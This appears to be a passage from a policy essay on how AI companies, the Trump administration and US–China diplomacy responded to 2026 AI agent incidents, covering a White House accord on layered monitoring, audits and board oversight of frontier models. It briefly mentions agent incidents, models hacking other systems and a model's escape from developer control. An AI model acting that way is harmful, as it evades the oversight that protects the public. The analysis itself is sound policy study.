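Finnemore and Sikkink expect wars and depressions to start a search for new norms, because such events discredit the ideas that people blame for them. The 2026 agent incidents were much smaller, but the same reasoning applies. Defenders of the status quo need it to look tolerable, and they will struggle to dismiss a danger as imaginary soon after an attack.

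Opponents can also change their argument without changing their aim. American diplomats did this over space weapons, moving from denial to criticism of the proposed treaty and then to voluntary measures. Theory therefore predicts softer language after a shock both from opponents who have changed their minds and from skilled antipreneurs who haven't. A better test is whether an opponent now accepts a limit it couldn't drop at will.

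### Stated positions

| Actor | Before July 2026 | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for a voluntary federal partnership in 2025, but proposed federal audits by June 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules and paused training of its most capable models |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 and put $65 million into state-focused super PACs | Thought an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary, but signed the White House accord |
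| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and helped fund Leading the Future | No known change |
| Elon Musk | Supported SB 1047, though his company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act | Endorsed a call to slow down and signed the accord |
| Nvidia | Lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to China | Signed the accord |
| Trump administration | Fought state AI laws and set up voluntary testing | Refused to put on "brakes", backed the accord and showed some openness to "guardrails" |
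| Leading accelerationists | Said that delay costs lives and that "Doomer narratives" were wrong | No known change |

OpenAI seems to have changed its position most. On 9 September it called for binding rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). But its position had begun to change before the July attack on Hugging Face. By June it had posted a blueprint for a federal framework, whose main requirements included evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that these requirements depended on steps the blueprint left out.

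OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of its position than its statements are, because a company loses revenue by withholding a model but not by making an endorsement. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, it had its own reasons to be careful. The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. A company may also be willing to withhold its own product and still oppose a law that lets others block it.

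On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the access. Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay without announcing similar commitments. Musk had supported SB 1047, so his endorsement was hardly a change of position.

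The endorsements soon led four paying subscribers to AI chatbots to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Whatever the merits of the case, it points to a weakness of voluntary restraint. Competitors may be breaking the law if they agree to hold back, a risk they would not face if a statute required them to do so.

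Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had chosen to delay a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, later sounded more worried. He had urged Trump in 2025 to win the "AI War", but in November 2026 he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He asked AI researchers to leave the "default path". Someone who opposes every AI law could make the same appeal to colleagues.

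Andreessen Horowitz and the accelerationists have been more consistent. The spokesman for Leading the Future, which the firm helped to fund, was still counting Senate votes against regulation after the election. Accelerationists oppose limits in principle, so a shock should affect them less than it would affect a company that mainly worries about costs.

Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI development, but his statements about its dangers have varied. In September he called fear of an AI takeover a "hoax" while addressing a technology conference over Jensen Huang's phone, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Yet *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September that he was not against some guardrails. Six days later he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry, and on 26 September he said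 that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes".

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control, which the law firm Arnold & Porter sets out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026):

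1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, such as help with chemical weapons, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

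The signatories were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it directly. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

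The audits are the most demanding part, but they are vaguely defined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the results. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she might gain from stricter standards, but the question is a good one. Hadfield and Clark's warning about private regulators also applies.

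The accord could still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter explains that regulators or customers might sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it breaks its promises, and that a listed company could face claims that it misled investors. Courts might eventually treat the four layers as evidence of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. A deceptive-practices suit is plausible, given that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas in October for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

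### A defensive concession or a first step?

The timing of the White House's executive order and industry accord suggests a concession, though Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. At the signing, JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

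The accord may be a step back from the administration's earlier position. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House then "went in the other direction". Arnold & Porter sees no conflict, since both measures are voluntary. But under the June order the government checks the model, while under the accord the developer hires the checker. Whether the accord increases or reduces scrutiny depends on whether companies use it in addition to the government's tests or to avoid them.

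The accord's text gives some support to the more hopeful reading. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord also says that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the four layers, including those that did not sign. That is a norm by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition, and campaigners can quote it when a company falls short.

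The signatories may have had different motives. Amodei could have signed to help a law pass, and Zuckerberg to show that no law was needed. Their later conduct should help to show which motive each had. A company that sees the accord as a first step towards a law would name its auditor, publish findings that embarrass it and support a bill making audits compulsory. If the company signed as a concession, it would cite the accord as a reason to reject that bill, and would probably lose interest in audits once Congress stopped threatening to act. If a signatory skipped its audit and neither its rivals nor its customers objected, the accord would not have created much of a norm.

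### October to December

The administration's later measures were mostly voluntary or administrative. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, promised an assessment of risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during agent training and testing.

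The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that it will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It will also incorporate the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which was created to challenge state laws. This is fairly strong evidence that the accord did not replace the campaign against binding state rules.

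Trump's language softened again after the election. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. He added that regulation must not leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. China does regulate generative AI. If Trump's condition is that American rules be no stricter than Chinese ones, the rules he would accept depend largely on who briefs him about China.

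Trump did want to make the term "super intelligence" compulsory. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon require it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The article describes the new name as part of an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image. That makes it a simple form of counter-framing, although it may not reassure everyone, because it suggests machines cleverer than people.

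Other politicians went further than the White House. California had already passed laws in September to certify independent AI evaluators and register auditors. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation in November. But the CCIA was still asking for a single national approach in early December.

### The US–China dialogue

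If the US and China restrained AI together, opponents of limits could no longer argue that rules bind only Americans. Teams from the two governments discussed AI around their trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

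*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. Under both, the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The statements use different names for the subject, which Beijing still calls AI. Neither mentions a limit on what either country may build.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Because the principle is unwritten, both armed forces are free to decide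 what "involved" means. The two leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, the same week that American diplomats in Geneva were resisting negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

The dialogue doesn't fit the idea of a defensive concession very well, because there was no imminent stronger US–China agreement for it to prevent. But it could become a reason to avoid other forums. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and he could now say that the countries that matter most are already talking.

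A precedent from 1963 is more encouraging. That June, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline that limited no weapons, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline didn't cause the treaty, which diplomats had discussed for years, but it didn't become a substitute for it. For AI, signs of progress would include a written definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, and a warning that one government sends despite the embarrassment. If governments don't use the channel during the next serious accident, it will have achieved little.

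### Other explanations for the changes

The before-and-after comparison has no control group, because every actor in the table heard about the same incidents. Autonomous weapons, a subject the incidents barely touched, offer a partial substitute. Le Poidevin's diplomatic source thought that the American position on them had hardened during the six months before September, so the administration was not becoming friendlier to limits in general. Its warmer words about frontier AI may have been a response to the incidents, or it may have offered them more readily because they committed it to so little.

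The election is another possible cause. The accord came five weeks before the vote, when candidates already knew that AI was unpopular, and Trump offered to work with Democrats days after they won Congress. But the election result can't explain the September statements, or Brockman's decision that month to withdraw a planned donation to Leading the Future.

In November, after the agent incidents, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. The announcement also followed a separate scandal over Huang and chip exports to China, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents made the company more cautious.

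Public statements may also differ from what companies ask for in private. A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained. The bill would require registered outside evaluators to assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The government could ask a court to block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's SB 53.

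Safety advocates called Anthropic's private draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Nathan Calvin said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Anthropic then promised to revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The draft disappointed Anthropic's allies even though the company had called for a slowdown, so the private requests of companies that oppose a slowdown could differ from their public statements at least as much.

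Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act should provide a better test in the new Congress. It would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. The companies that signed the accord have already accepted outside audits in principle, so they would have to explain any objection to making them compulsory.
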